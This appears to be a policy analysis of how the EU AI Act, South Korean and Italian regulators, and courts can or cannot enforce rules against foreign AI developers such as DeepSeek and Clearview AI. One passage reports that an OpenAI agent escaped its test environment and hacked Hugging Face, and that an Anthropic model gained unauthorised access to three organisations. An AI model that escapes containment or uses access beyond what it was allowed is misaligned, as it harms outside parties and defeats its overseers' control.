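No regulator seems to have published figures on DeepSeek's use before and after restricting the app. When South Korea's downloads stopped, Nam said his commission did not yet know how many people had the app. DeepSeek's global downloads outpaced ChatGPT's in the first 19 days after launch, according to an estimate in Lee (2025), in *MMM*. The app had been in the Italian stores for about two weeks when it disappeared, so many of the keenest users had probably already downloaded it.

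Worldwide usage figures are hard to connect to the bans. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes DeepSeek as constrained in the West but up 960% worldwide. A Microsoft report put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and about 43% in Russia, according to a news story reposted by LexisNexis (2026). In many places, its popularity coincided with the use of Chinese phones that have it as the default chatbot, and Western services are often unavailable where its share is highest. Those factors could explain much of the pattern even without the bans.

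Website visits would be a better test, since people who lost the app could still open a browser. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, tracked monthly visits from 135 countries to 20 American and Chinese chatbot sites, as Conversable Economist (2026) describes. Their data run from April 2024 to May 2025, covering the months before and after both the Italian and South Korean measures.

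Critics who call the bans symbolic have a good case in Italy. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced that it had blocked DeepSeek, but officials at another authority were chatting with it that December. The app disappeared from the stores, but DeepSeek had removed it before the ban, after receiving a list of questions.

South Korea is the best evidence on the other side. Within three months of the commission's first letter, DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano, added an age check and gave users new choices. Some of this might have happened anyway as the product matured after a hurried launch, but the Korean privacy policy and the local agent were clearly responses to the regulator. The commission got these changes without a formal ban and offered DeepSeek a way back into the app stores that did not require moving its data out of China.

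## The EU AI Act and developers based outside Europe

DeepSeek made changes that South Korea sought partly because it wanted to return to the app stores there. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers everywhere face a similar choice between obeying the rules and staying out of a market of about 450 million people. This gives the EU power over companies that want European customers, but much less over a company with no revenue or assets in Europe.

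### Which foreign developers the Act covers

The Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act also covers foreign providers and business users of an AI system if its output is used in the EU. If a Spanish company sends job applications to a Toronto firm that ranks them with AI, the Toronto firm is covered even if it has never sold software in Europe. This output rule applies to complete systems but not to models on their own.

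*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that keeping a model in-house does not always exempt its developer from the Act either. Under the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market if its developer needs it to provide a service to others, or if its use affects the rights of people in the EU.

### A representative in Europe

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market (*Article 54*). The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office can deal with the representative as well as the provider, or instead of the provider, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose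 AI models* (2024).

A representative who suspects that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This would warn the Commission of a problem but leave it without a contact in Europe for that provider.

The European duty to appoint a representative is weaker than the one Brazil imposed on X, because the fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models fall on the provider rather than the representative. Law firms and specialist companies offer to act as representatives for a fee, so a developer can have one without owning any property in Europe.

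Open-weight developers don't need a representative in the EU if they publish the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They are also exempt from writing technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). Under Commission guidelines from 2025, the exemption doesn't apply if the licence forbids commercial use or makes large users negotiate separate terms, as some new Chinese licences do.

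The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each. Multiplying those numbers by each other and by six, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but unless it does, a developer can publish a model trained with as much compute as V3 without appointing a representative in Europe.

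### Fines, dates and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A developer with no revenue could still owe €15 million. The Commission can also demand information, test a model, require the provider to reduce its risks, and ask for the model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

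Providers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, left the enforcement date unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025).

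The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that run on the provider's own model, such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's chatbot. Officials can enter a provider's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

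The AI Office now has the powers of a product safety regulator over these systems, a less obvious change that may matter more for companies abroad. If a system poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the Office can require internet companies to restrict access to the system's website. Italy's data protection authority lacked this power when DeepSeek's website stayed open. The AI Office does not seem to have used it yet, and a privacy complaint might not count as a serious risk.

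### Three developers

The table applies these rules to a US company with offices and revenue in the EU, a Chinese company with neither, and a small developer outside the EU that only publishes weights.

| | US company with EU offices | Chinese company with no EU presence | Developer that only publishes weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | Required | Required, unless the open-source exemption applies | Not required, unless the licence is too restrictive or the model poses systemic risk |
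| Whom the Commission can order to act | The company | The company, and internet companies if its chatbot poses a serious risk | The developer |
| Whom it can fine | The company | The company | The developer, if anyone knows who it is |
| What it can probably collect | The full fine | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| What an order can achieve | Change or withdraw the model | Cut off most casual users of the chatbot | Change future versions |

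The US company is the easy case legally, because courts in EU countries enforce the Commission's fines and could seize the company's bank accounts or payments from European customers. Enforcement is harder politically. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

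A Chinese company could ignore a fine, and if it has not appointed a representative in the EU, the Commission can only write to it in China. DeepSeek told Italian authorities in 2025 that it had not entered the Italian market. That would be a poor defence under the AI Act if Europeans were using its service, but the Commission could win the argument and still not collect the fine.

The developer that publishes weights may be a company, a university or a few volunteers. If volunteers publish a model without commercial activity, the Act may not cover them. The Commission can ask a known developer to withdraw a model, but the developer cannot delete other people's copies.

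In the last two cases, the Commission and national regulators have more power over European companies that use the models. For example, Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software for managing product design, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang, 2026). Siemens is responsible for the AI systems it sells, whoever trained the underlying model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model using more than a third of the original training compute generally becomes the provider of the new model. Few customers retrain a model that heavily, so in most cases nobody in Europe takes over the original developer's duties.

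### What regulators collected from Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company with no presence in Europe, collected billions of photographs from the internet, including many of Europeans, and built a face recognition service for police. Several European regulators found that this broke data protection law and fined the company.

| Country | Year | Fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
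| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for not obeying the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million, which Clearview appealed |

The EU fines against Clearview add up to €95.7 million, and none of the regulators seems to have announced a payment. Clearview said it had no offices or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch regulator then said it would look into holding the directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who may be easier to pressure if they want to travel to Europe.

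In Britain, Clearview disputed whether the law covered it. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal considered their work outside the law's scope. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, even if its customers did the monitoring, and that having foreign governments as customers did not exempt a private company from the law. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

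The ruling helps regulators claim authority over companies that collect data from abroad, but a fine on Clearview would be as hard for Britain to collect as its fines on 4chan.

Regulators had more success against Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police about €250,000 for using the service. Clearview loses a market if European police forces won't use it, and its statement that it had no EU customers suggests that targeting customers worked. But this has not stopped Clearview from collecting Europeans' photographs.

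Americans had more success with a lawsuit based largely on an Illinois privacy law. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $52 million. They got shares because Clearview could not afford a large payment. Even a court with power over the company therefore could not have made it pay all the European fines quickly.

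A ban on AI systems that create fake intimate images of real people took effect on 2 December 2026 and may soon raise the same problem. The Omnibus prohibits both selling such systems and using them for this purpose, so authorities can act against a European user even if the app's developer is out of reach.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use. The Office also asked more than 30 companies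 about copyright. A company that doesn't answer can get a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

Some of the questions concerned two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient.

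Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the Act's duties depend on placing something on the market, and a model in a test environment may not be on the market yet. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had nevertheless warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

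The Commission does not seem to have fined any developer under these rules yet. Soares reports that its AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions, which makes sense given the size of that staff and companies' willingness to talk.

Most large American developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that describes how to comply with the Act. France's Mistral has signed it too. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign but must still obey the Act, and Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

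No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Zhang reports that about 190 organisations signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese developer did. Zhang thinks committing to the European market could bring Chinese developers into conflict with Chinese limits on exporting advanced models, while staying out of the codes makes compliance more expensive. The companies that have engaged most with the AI Office therefore seem to be mainly those it could have fined anyway.

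### Leaving the market

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. Once a government makes a rule, a company can comply or evade it. The government can tolerate evasion or extend its enforcement abroad, and a company that finds the rules too expensive can leave the market. They add that governments compete with one another, so a company can move to a country with weaker rules or threaten to do so.

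A developer does not escape the AI Act just by moving out of the EU. If a French company moved to Texas and kept selling its model in France, it would have almost the same duties and would also need a representative in the EU. But the Commission would have fewer offices to inspect and less property to seize. A company that sells to large European businesses would find it hard to cut its remaining ties to Europe, because it needs contracts, local staff and a way to get paid, while a company offering a free chatbot needs none of these.

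Some companies have instead withheld or delayed products in the EU. Since September 2024, Meta's licences for several Llama models that can process images have excluded people and companies based there. Apple launched its AI features in the EU about six months late and blamed competition law. In 2023 Google delayed its Bard chatbot in Europe while Ireland's privacy regulator asked questions. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply to any of these launches, so these cases are better evidence of the combined effect of European technology law than of the Act's own effect.

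A European company can usually get a copy of an open-weight model even if the licence excludes the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. Meta can therefore avoid a provider's duties, while a small company that ignores the licence takes on all of them, probably without the information about training that it would need to comply.

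Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to keep separate rules on the issues they care about most, and doubt that companies will adopt European AI rules worldwide. Their model is deliberately simple, and a few examples of withdrawals can't show how often companies leave. But it explains why the Commission might hesitate to fine a developer heavily. Europeans could lose a product they use and might replace it with open-weight models from developers the Commission has even less power over.

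### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or uses. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies develop the most advanced systems.

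They mainly argue, as Ansari does, that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many leading models at coding. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Training compute is also getting harder to define. A regulator has to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute an older model used to produce training data for a new one. Each choice gives companies a way to stay just below the limit.

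Annual spending is easier to check, because companies already keep accounts and large ones have auditors. Company-wide rules could also cover risks that arise before a product exists, such as stolen research or an employee who sabotages safety systems. They would suit the summer's hacking incidents better than the AI Act does, because nobody would need to decide whether an agent in a test environment was on the market.

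A spending threshold would miss a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by retraining an open-weight one. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want rules for companies to be the only rules, and they say their proposal is aimed at the most advanced systems. Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper, but the argument about compute thresholds doesn't depend on his politics.

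The proposal was written mainly for the United States, which already has power over the companies that would be covered. In the EU, it would improve the rules for an American developer with a Dublin office but add little power over a developer in China. The Commission would need the Chinese developer's help to check its spending, and would find it no easier to collect a fine.

Company-based rules can still affect a developer abroad if they bind the businesses that deal with it. The US headquarters test for chips, for example, binds Nvidia rather than Chinese companies. The EU could similarly forbid European cloud providers and software companies from offering models by large developers that refuse to accept its rules. That would keep those models out of many European products and somewhat disadvantage companies like Siemens, but it wouldn't keep the models off private computers.
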